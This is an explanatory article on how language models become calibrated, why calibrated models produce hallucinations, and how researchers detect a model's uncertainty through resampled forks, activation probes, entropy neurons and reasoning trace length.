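Under log loss, a model that exaggerates from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers its loss a little when it is right and raises it much more when it is wrong. Under the linear rule, exaggerating always lowers the expected loss, so the best prediction is 1. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if honest probabilities minimise the expected loss, as they do under log loss but not under the linear rule.

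The same holds for any number of options. The average log loss equals the entropy of the true distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted distributions, which is zero only when they match. In the example, the entropy is 0.61 in natural-log units (0.88 bits), and predicting 0.9 adds a divergence of 0.15.

This shows where the loss is lowest, but not that a trained model gets there. Long contexts hardly ever occur twice, so a model can't count what followed each one. But calibration requires much less than perfect prediction. Suppose a model gives its top continuation a probability of 0.9 in a million places and is right in 70% of them. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 in all of these places would lower the loss by 0.15 per place, and doing so doesn't require knowing which predictions were wrong. Training should be good at removing errors that are this easy to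 correct.

### From wordings to meanings

Token-level calibration alone does not make a model write well. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated at the level of tokens, but they mostly write gibberish.

On a multiple-choice question the next token can be the whole answer, "A" or "B", and token probabilities are then a sensible measure of confidence. On an open question the same answer can take many forms. Imagine a weak model that gives these probabilities to complete replies when asked for the capital of France:

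| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rome | 0.30 |
| Paris | 0.28 |
| It's Paris | 0.22 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.20 |

The most probable single reply is "Rome", although replies that mean Paris together have 70% of the probability. The correct wordings split this probability between them, an effect known as surface form competition. In *Interpretation Errors*, Holtzman (2023) classes it as a failure that comes from treating the probability of an answer option as its correctness.

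The remedy is to group the replies by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed this in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and others popularised a measure built on it, semantic entropy. If $\pi(k)$ is the total probability of all replies $z$ with meaning $k$, then

$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z \text{ means } k} p(z \mid \text{question}), \qquad H_{\text{sem}} = \sum_k \pi(k)\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(k)}$$

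In the example, the entropy is 1.98 bits over the four replies but only 0.88 bits over their two meanings, and the difference is uncertainty about wording.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler quantity, semantic confidence, which is the largest of the $\pi(k)$ and equals 0.70 here. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions on which its semantic confidence is 70%, the favoured meaning is right 70% of the time.

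Semantic entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. A model split evenly between two answers has a semantic confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. If the second half of its probability were spread evenly over five answers instead, the confidence would still be 0.5 but the entropy would be 2.16 bits. Entropy isn't a probability of being right, though, so it can't be calibrated the way semantic confidence can.

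Nobody can list every possible reply, so researchers estimate both quantities from samples. They ask the model the same question many times, sort the replies into groups and count the replies in each group. Farquhar and colleagues put two replies in the same group if each implies the other, while Nakkiran and colleagues had a second language model decide whether replies such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" are the same answer. Any mistakes in the sorting carry over into the confidence score.

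### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

If a model reproduced the distribution of its training text exactly, its probabilities would be right however its outputs were grouped. Real models fall well short of this, and log loss scores particular strings of tokens without regard to meaning, so it is surprising that a model's confidence in meanings is accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a three-step explanation but fully prove only one of the steps.

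The proved step is an equivalence between calibration and a certain kind of optimality. Take all the questions on which a model has semantic confidence $c$, and suppose its favoured meaning is right on a fraction $a$ of them. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the favoured answer by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one. Log loss over a whole reply is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so this changes the average loss per question by

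$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau$$

The first term comes from the rescaling, and the second from the questions on which the favoured answer is right. At $\tau = 0$ nothing changes and the slope is $c - a$. If the model is calibrated at this confidence level, so that $c = a$, no value of $\tau$ can lower the loss, because the function is convex (it curves upwards everywhere). If $c$ and $a$ differ, a small enough change in $\tau$ in the right direction lowers the loss.

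For example, if the model is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, the best adjustment multiplies the probabilities of the favoured wordings by about 0.64. After rescaling, the confidence is 60% and the loss drops by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the equivalence for every model, every way of grouping replies and every distribution of questions, allowing a separate adjustment at each confidence level. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to optimal in this sense.

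The next step assumes that a base model has already made every improvement to its loss that is easy for it to learn. This assumption comes from earlier work on neural networks and has a partial proof. Roughly, the proof shows that if small networks can represent an adjustment, that adjustment can't reduce the loss of the best slightly larger network. Actual training may not find the best network of a given size, so the proof may not apply to trained models. But the assumption is fairly weak, since it doesn't require the model to be globally optimal.

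It remains to say when adjusting semantic confidence is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it can't lower the probability of all the Paris-type replies in one go. It has to change its token probabilities from the first token on, and for this it needs an estimate of where each token leads. Let $g$ be the probability that the reply ends up with the favoured meaning if it continues with a given token. The adjusted probability of that token is then proportional to

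$$p(\text{token}) \times \left(1 - g + g\,e^{\tau}\right)$$

The adjustment gives the opening token "Paris" ($g = 1$) a factor of 0.64 and "Rome" ($g = 0$) a factor of 1. If 90% of the replies that open with "The" go on to name Paris, "The" gets a factor of 0.68. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model can make this adjustment, provided that the values of $g$ are available. The claim that training will find the adjustment is a conjecture.

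Together, the three steps imply that a base model should be semantically calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It has to anticipate, for example, that it will say "Paris" about 70% of the time, but it doesn't have to know the right answer.

### What 650 evaluations found

The theory makes three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models post-trained with something other than a proper loss may not be calibrated, because the equivalence no longer applies. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, can also break calibration, because the model often can't predict its answer until it has done the reasoning.

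Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used four datasets: GSM8K (school maths problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models). Each prompt included five worked examples in the desired style, which was a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought. They drew 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1, for up to 10,000 questions per dataset, and measured calibration with a smoothed version of the ECE. This gave more than 650 evaluations.

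| Model | Style of reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or phrase, or full sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Chain of thought | Underconfident in maths |
| Post-trained | Word or phrase, or full sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained | Chain of thought | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Model size made little difference to calibration. Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error across base models that answered directly. Small models get more questions wrong, but their answers also vary more, by about the amount needed to keep them calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found better calibration in larger models, so the result may be specific to semantic confidence. A different kind of miscalibration, the errors that build up as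 a model generates text, doesn't seem to improve with size either. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reviews work in which models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters accumulated such errors at essentially the same rate. Its explanation is that natural language follows a power law with an exponent close to 1, for which theory predicts almost no gain in calibration from scale.

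The effect of post-training is clearest in three versions of Mistral-7B. The first is the base model. The second was also trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the third had both this training and further training on pairs of answers with one marked as better (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as the original training and DPO does not use a proper loss. In the abstract of their conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues write more broadly that instruction-tuning procedures systematically break calibration, but the Mistral comparison suggests that the kind of loss matters more than whether a model is trained further.

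Rewards for correct answers have a similar problem. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, the first of which is right 70% of the time on questions of this kind, and gives the first with probability $p$. With one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, or $0.3 + 0.4p$. This is one minus the linear loss in the first table and is highest when the model always gives the first answer. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-Level Reward*, describe such a reward as indifferent to confidence, with no penalty for a confident wrong answer.

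Base models that reason step by step are underconfident, partly because of how semantic confidence is calculated. If 30 of 50 chains of thought reach the right answer and the rest reach various other answers, the confidence is 60%. But the most common answer may be right on almost every question of this type, which would put accuracy near 100%. The same base models were well calibrated on the same maths problems when they had to answer immediately, so the subject doesn't explain the underconfidence.

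Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the central condition more directly. They gave each of five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original ones stay fixed. They trained each adapter to produce the model's own distribution of final answers straight from the question. When the model reasoned before answering, the adapter had to reproduce that distribution without the reasoning. Calibration was good when the adapter came close to the model's real distribution and poor when it didn't.

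This test is useful because it predicts calibration without needing the correct answers. But it is small, covering only 15 combinations of model size and style, all on GSM8K. The poorly calibrated cases were the chain-of-thought ones and the smallest model writing full sentences, so much of the correlation reflects the contrast between reasoning and answering directly. Any other difference between those two conditions could also produce the correlation.

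The theory also helps explain an earlier finding by Guo and colleagues that many image classifiers were overconfident, even though they are also trained on log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to when training stops. People who train image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue after the loss on new data has begun to rise, whereas developers of language models watch that loss and stop before it rises.

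### What calibration leaves open

Calibration is a property of a set of questions, so it can't be checked on a single answer. A model could be calibrated on a trivia quiz the way Ann was on her ten questions, by learning only what fraction of such questions it usually gets right and using that fraction as its confidence in every answer.

Log loss pushes a model beyond overall calibration, to the extent that the model can tell questions apart. Suppose a quiz is half geography and half chemistry, and a model gets 90% of the geography and 50% of the chemistry right. If it is 70% confident on every question, it is perfectly calibrated on the whole quiz, with an average loss of 0.61. If it were 90% confident on geography and 50% on chemistry, the loss would fall to 0.51. The same incentive applies to any division of the questions that the model can recognise, including between names it has often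 seen and names it hasn't.

Nakkiran and colleagues state a version of this for whole datasets. A model is calibrated on each of two datasets if and only if its loss can't be improved by adjustments that also depend on which dataset a question comes from. If the model can't tell the datasets apart, it can't make these adjustments, and it can stay overconfident on one and underconfident on the other while being calibrated on average.

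The questions also have to resemble the training text. Base models don't train on trivia quizzes alone, so the theory has to assume that a large and varied training set works as though it contained each test. Nakkiran and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about popular misconceptions. For these questions, the most likely continuation of ordinary text may be the misconception, so a model can match the text closely and still be confidently wrong.

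Another gap is that the theory covers only the probability of the favoured meaning, not the probabilities of the second or third answers. Calibrating the entire distribution would take a family of adjustments too large for a model to learn from samples. So if a base model gives 70% to Paris and 20% to Lyon, we have some reason to trust the 70% but much less to trust the 20%.

### Why calibrated models make things up

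Kalai and Vempala argue that low loss can even require a model to generate false statements about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence reporting which sandwich a named woman ate the previous Tuesday, at which restaurant, and why she chose it. A model that predicts text well should give sentences like this some probability, because people write them. But if a model makes one up, it will almost certainly be false. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

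The argument begins with the Good–Turing estimate of how much a training set leaves out. Suppose the set contains 1,000 statements of arbitrary facts, and 200 of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in the set. Any of those 200 would have been new if it had come last, so about 20% of further statements from the same source should state facts that the set doesn't contain.

A model with a low loss has to give these new statements some probability. If it gave all its probability to facts it had already seen, it would assign zero to a fifth of future text, and its log loss would be infinite. A calibrated model therefore puts about 20% of its probability on unseen statements. By assumption, it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods, and the model produces a falsehood about a fifth of the time.

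Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by $n$, the size of the training set, and Mis is the model's miscalibration. With a training set of 100 million statements, an MF of 20%, a million falsehoods for every fact and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 19.9%. The bound can't be much improved, because Kalai and Vempala construct a well-calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than MF.

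This version is useless for birthdays because each person has only 364 wrong dates, which makes the third term 0.82 and the bound negative. The later theorem by Kalai and colleagues fixes this, allows for prompts, and counts "I don't know" as a valid reply. It gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for a calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, 20% of which are facts that appear once.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a lower bound on a model's error rate by comparing generation with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. The classifier for this task is given an equal mix of true statements from the training distribution and random false ones, and it labels a statement valid if the model's probability for it is above a fixed threshold. The model's rate of generating errors is then at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus a term for miscalibration.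 The bound also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. For example, a trigram model can't use the first word of the sentence, "She" or "He", when it completes "lost it and was completely out of", so on an even mix of the two it must choose the wrong one of "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) justify the assumption of calibration much as Nakkiran and colleagues do. They consider multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor and show that the miscalibration term equals the slope of the loss as that factor changes. If the slope isn't zero, this simple rescaling can still lower the loss.

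The other assumptions are more restrictive. The original paper supposes that every training document is true, that each contains at most one fact and that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. Relaxing most of these would probably add errors. Errors could fall, however, without the most important assumption, which is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. Real facts are rarely so arbitrary. If someone has lunch at the same place every day, a model that learns the pattern can guess well about days it has never read about. Kalai and Vempala allow for some irregularity, but they accept that facts with a mild systematic component may not fit and that the messiness of the real world might lower the minimum error rate.

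The bound doesn't cover facts that appear often, such as national capitals, or facts that follow from rules, such as 17 < 252,395. It also doesn't explain why models have so often invented references to books and articles. Most publications appear in several places, including indexes and authors' own pages, so few should appear only once. Kalai and Vempala suspect that limited model capacity is the cause.

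Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the real cause of falsehoods. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that under the same main assumptions innovation leads to falsehoods with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. Calibration matters only because it forces a model to innovate when the training data leave a lot out. To avoid these falsehoods, a model would have to stop producing new statements of this kind. Neither more data nor other forms of miscalibration would be enough if it kept producing them. Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the text could produce it, and has no other notion of truth.

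Experimental results are consistent with this account. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) deliberately made models miscalibrated by concentrating their probability on well-learned facts, and the models hallucinated less. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects more broadly that calibration can't deal with errors caused by a wrong internal picture of the world. This is correct, but it doesn't contradict the bound, which concerns only one statistical source of error.

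Despite the title of their paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues do not think falsehoods are unavoidable. They describe a system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bound does not apply to this system because it is a very bad predictor of text. Post-training can move a model in the same direction, but tests that give no credit for "I don't know" push it back towards guessing.

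The same training produces both accurate confidence and invented facts, and the two are compatible. If a base model has no information about a person's birthday, the best it can do is give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. Its semantic confidence is then 0.3%, and it is right 0.3% of the time, which is perfect calibration. The falsehood appears only when the sampling routine draws one of the dates and the text states it as fact.

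"Calibration" also has two meanings here. Nakkiran and colleagues use it to mean that confidence matches how often answers are right. In the lower bound, it means the model's probabilities match how often statements occur in text. An assistant that always replies "I don't know" when asked for an obscure birthday is badly miscalibrated in the second sense, because people who write about birthdays usually give a date. But it could still be perfectly calibrated in the first sense on the questions it does answer.

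## Does the model register alternative continuations while it writes?

Once a model has written a made-up birthday, it conditions every later prediction on that date. The model had also given other dates some probability, but the finished sentence doesn't show what they were. The network might still hold a trace of these alternatives. To look for it, researchers first need to know where in an answer the model could plausibly have continued differently.

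### Finding the tokens where an answer forks

The probability of the final answer is a poor guide to this. If a model reasons its way to "the answer is D", the token "D" usually has a probability near 1, because the sentences before it already imply it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a method called Forking Paths Analysis that examines every token along the way:

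1. The model writes one answer, the base path, by always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position, the researchers take every token that had a probability of at least 5%, attach it to the text so far, and have the model finish the answer 30 times.
3. A second model extracts the final answer from each completion.
4. The researchers combine these final answers into an outcome distribution for that position, giving more weight to the completions of more probable tokens.

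A forking token is a token that sharply changes the probabilities of the possible outcomes. For example, suppose two tokens are possible at some position. The first has a probability of 0.6 and leads to the answer "40" in 90% of completions. The second has a probability of 0.4 and leads to it in 20%. Before the choice, the probability of "40" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Afterwards it is either 0.90 or 0.20, depending on the token chosen.

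By the same arithmetic, an answer's probability before a token is at least the token's probability times the answer's probability once that token is written. So if one token takes an answer from 40% to 100%, that token can't have had a probability above 40%. A large fork therefore always involves an uncertain next token. But most uncertain tokens change only the wording, so identifying the forks requires resampling.

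Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 on a few dozen questions from each of seven tasks, using about a million tokens per answer. They then used a statistical model to test each outcome distribution for sudden changes.

| Task | Answers with at least one sudden change | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
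| AQuA (algebra) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (stories) | 7% | 0.27 |

Survival estimates the chance of sampling a whole answer without picking a token that would move the outcome far from the base path's outcome. It is low everywhere because small risks add up over many tokens. The two columns can differ, as they do for CoinFlip, where the outcome never changed suddenly along the base path but less likely alternative tokens often led to a different outcome.

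One HotpotQA question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia" and the distribution concentrated on Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. A later step put Sara in a film she wasn't in. Confidence would be about 40% if measured at the start of this answer and about 100% if measured at the end.

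In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s² but gave the result as 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. The token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. Some less obvious token choices also affected the answer. In one maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model followed "weekly consumption" with an opening bracket or with "by". Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence on a single token may mean that models don't plan their final answers but settle them as they write each token.

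With only 30 completions, some movement in the outcome distribution will be noise. If half of all completions would give a certain answer, a sample of 30 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis on 100 exam questions with 200 completions per token, and used 1,000 per token for two of the questions. It tested two 8-billion-parameter models, one of them trained for reasoning, and generated nearly 1.8 billion tokens. As the samples grew, most of the small movements disappeared at the rate expected of sampling noise, but the sharp changes at forks remained. So most tokens hardly affect the outcome, and a few affect it a great deal. This has not yet been tested on larger models, longer answers or open-ended questions.

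### The word "loss"

Forking Paths Analysis uses only a model's outputs, so it can show that alternatives existed but not that the network represented them. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combined this analysis with measurements of activations in Llama-3.2 3B, a small model from Meta.

The main example is an algebra problem. A book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the question is what profit or loss it makes at 25.75. The cost price is 27.50 / 1.10 = 25.00, so selling at 25.75 gains 0.75, a profit of 3%. The model worked out the cost price correctly, but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss as follows", subtracted the selling price from the cost price, and chose "3% loss".

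The fork was the 114th token, the word "loss". Until then, the correct option, a 3% profit, was still a likely outcome, but the distribution moved sharply to a 3% loss afterwards.

Zur and colleagues then tried to steer the model back to the right option. They took 500 answers that ended in "3% profit" and 500 that ended in something else, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering vector. From each position in the base path, they added the vector to the activations and sampled ten continuations. They measured how much more often these ended in "3% profit" than they would have without steering. Steering worked fairly well up to the word "loss" and hardly at all after it.

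Across positions, steering success and the probability of "3% profit" without steering, both on a logarithmic scale, had a correlation of 0.57. The average correlation over four problems was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer.

Zur and colleagues tested only four problems, selected because the model's most common answer came up in only four to six of ten attempts. The result may therefore not apply to questions on which the model is confident from the start. The many positions within one answer add less evidence than they seem to, since neighbouring positions share nearly all their text. The correlation is also with the probability of one answer, not with how spread out the distribution is. The result most directly shows that a model is easier to push towards an answer it might have given anyway.

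A simpler explanation could also account for the sudden drop. Once the text contains "calculate the loss", readers would expect a loss to follow, and steering towards "profit" has to overcome those words. That would make steering harder at that point even if the network had never represented the alternative.

### How much is already in the text?

A second experiment by Zur and colleagues deals with this problem by comparing two readers. For ten algebra problems, they trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution at each token from Llama's activations. They trained other probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-2 2B as it read the same text. Gemma's activations can reflect what the words imply, but they contain nothing specific to how Llama would continue. The loss here is the KL divergence between the predicted and actual outcome distributions, so lower is better:

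| Prediction based on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| The most common answer only | 0.85 |
| Gemma's activations | 0.19 |
| Llama's own activations | 0.11 |

Using Llama's activations lowers the loss by 0.74 compared with guessing the most common answer, and using Gemma's lowers it by 0.66. Gemma, which has only read the text, therefore provides about 89% of the improvement. Only the remaining 0.08 could reflect information about the alternatives that is specific to Llama.

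Even that difference has other possible explanations. Gemma is the smaller model and may understand the problems less well. The test positions also came from the same answers as the training positions, so a probe could do well partly by identifying which part of an answer a position came from. With ten problems, the result is a reason to run a larger study with a stronger model as the second reader, but it isn't yet good evidence that a model keeps its own record of the continuations it didn't write.

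### Reading the spread before the first word

The case is stronger for short factual answers, where there is no chain of reasoning for a second reader to use. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning, from a single pass through the network. They labelled each question by sampling ten answers, calculating their semantic entropy and marking it as high or low. They didn't need to know the correct answers, because the probes predict only how much the model's own answers vary.

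The probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse on activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The models ranged from Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to versions of Llama with 70 billion.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration requires a base model to anticipate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, and at least a rough version of that information is present before the first token. A probe can't show that the model uses this information, but most of the models in this study had also been trained well enough to answer from memory, so they had to retrieve something from the question anyway.

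Some of the probes' scores come from recognising the type of question, which takes no information about what the model knows. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the probes did very well even in the early layers of Llama-2 7B. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low semantic entropy.

A further test makes it less likely that such clues explain everything. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B the same trivia questions, each with a passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe had been trained without passages, but its estimated probability of high entropy, previously concentrated around 0.9, also fell. A probe that reacted only to rare names should not have changed this way, because the names were still in the questions.

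These probes detected wrong answers on new datasets better than probes trained directly on correctness, by 2 to 11 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. Kossen and colleagues suggest this is because how much a model's answers vary is a property of the model itself, while correctness depends on facts outside it. Sampling ten answers and measuring their spread still worked better than the probes, but took about ten times as much computation.

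### Rhymes chosen in advance

The spread of a model's possible answers is a single number, and the model could represent that number without representing any of the answers. Researchers can look for the candidate answers themselves in rhyming poetry, where only a few words can end a line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). The model ended the second line with "rabbit".

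At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green".

This is the clearest evidence that a model can represent alternative continuations in advance, because changing the candidates changed the line. It also counts against the idea that models choose every word only when they reach it. But rhyme is a special case, because the first line sets the sound on which the second must end, and most text has no such constraint. The researchers' method of tracing features also gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

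To register uncertainty between two candidates, the model must do more than hold both. The relative strength of the features would also have to match how often the model goes on to choose each word, and this experiment didn't establish that.

### Neurons that lower confidence

Networks also contain components that change how confident a prediction is but have little effect on which token is most likely. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how one kind, entropy neurons, operates. These neurons are in the last MLP, and they write large vectors to the residual stream in directions that the final matrix maps to almost zero. In the smallest GPT-2 model, about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on any logit.

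They affect the output through the normalisation step just before that matrix, which divides the whole vector by a measure of its size. Suppose the part of the vector that determines the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, making the total length 5. If normalisation brings every vector to the same length, the useful part ends up at three fifths of the size it would have had without the neuron, and the logits shrink by the same factor. This has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.67. In the earlier four-colour example, "blue" would fall from 0.50 to 0.40 and the entropy would rise from 1.75 to 1.91 bits, but the order of the colours would not change.

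Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by fixing neurons at their average activity, once with the normalisation free to adjust and once with its scale frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two conditions gave similar results. For entropy neurons, freezing the scale removed about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, confirmed the mechanism by retraining GPT-2 models to work without normalisation. In the medium-sized version, disabling the three strongest entropy neurons then no longer affected the loss. The retrained model was also overconfident, and its average entropy had fallen from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues think the neurons' lost effect is unlikely to explain all of this overconfidence, since removing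 normalisation also affects the rest of the network.

The evidence suggests that entropy neurons can be active even when the next token is easy to predict, so their activity is not a reliable sign that the model is unsure. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model could predict each token with high confidence, and several entropy neurons changed their activity markedly. Limiting one of them to its earlier average cut the entropy of the output by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence while the text was highly predictable. Its activity also dropped when the experimenters disabled attention heads that detect repetition.

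The neuron therefore responds when the rest of the network tends towards extreme confidence, and it works as a hedge. On ordinary text it slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. This trade lowers the average log loss because even a rare confident error adds so much to the average. A neuron can provide this hedge without any information about whether a particular prediction is wrong.

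Later work suggests that entropy neurons do a little more than scale the logits. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". With 12 entropy neurons switched off, the small model Phi-1.5 changed its answer from "English" to "Japanese". Such changes were rare, with only 0.4% of learned answers switching. Among prompts where the model had first given neither the learned answer nor the context's, 2.5% switched to the context's answer, compared with 0.3% when the experimenters switched off random neurons. The effect was larger than for nearly all random sets of neurons in three models, but less distinctive in two others.

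Entropy neurons also don't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and the assistants built from them have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar properties.

### Longer reasoning as a warning sign

Models trained for reasoning can write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives them many chances to reach a fork. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that longer reasoning traces went with less reliable answers, which makes trace length a useful measure of confidence. It performed about as well as asking the model how confident it was, and the two measures were complementary. The relationship between length and reliability held after they adjusted for problem difficulty and for a bias towards length in a common training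 method. High-entropy tokens, which they also call forking tokens, played a key part in this relationship.

The length of a model's output can indicate uncertainty even if the model doesn't represent that uncertainty anywhere. A model that keeps reaching uncertain choices, trying an approach and going back will write more, so someone who counts the tokens can use the total as a warning.

Devic and colleagues attribute the signal largely to reasoning training, which they found fundamentally alters the relationship between length and accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On a set of competition maths problems, length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. The average was 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others, and the best result came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. The researchers had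 preregistered the opposite prediction, which makes the result more convincing. They conclude that the signal depends on whether the task produces answers of very different lengths.

The same study found that length transferred between benchmarks less well than any other signal it measured. When the researchers fitted it on one benchmark and applied it to another, its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 in every model. A length that suggests an error on a school maths problem may be normal on a harder one. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but the two groups overlapped heavily, so single cases are hard to judge by length even within a benchmark.

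On some tasks the relationship disappears or reverses. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models did slightly better when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 on the longest. A model can reason for longer because the task requires it, as well as because it is confused.

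How uncertainty changes over a reasoning trace may be more informative than the number of tokens. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarised these changes using features such as slope, and used them to predict whether the final answer was right, with an AUROC of up to 0.807 across five models. The differences between traces that led to right and wrong answers were subtle. In a Qwen model working on school maths, average entropy fell in much the same way before wrong answers as before right ones.

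## How does a model recognise unfamiliar ground?

Some of a model's uncertainty shows in whether it answers a question at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, and the model declined to answer. When they asked where Leo Barnhorst, a real player, was born, it replied "Berlin, Germany", although it had no reliable facts about him.

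The model could not answer either question correctly, so a signal that it lacked the fact should have stopped it from answering either one. Part of the explanation seems to be that models check whether a name is familiar, which is an imperfect substitute for checking whether they have the fact.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested two Gemma 2 models on facts about each. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations at the last token of each name into features, and recorded how often each feature was active.

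For each type of name $t$, let $f_t$ be the share of names on which a feature is active. Its score as a detector of unknown names is

$$s = \min_t \left(f_t^{\text{unknown}} - f_t^{\text{known}}\right)$$

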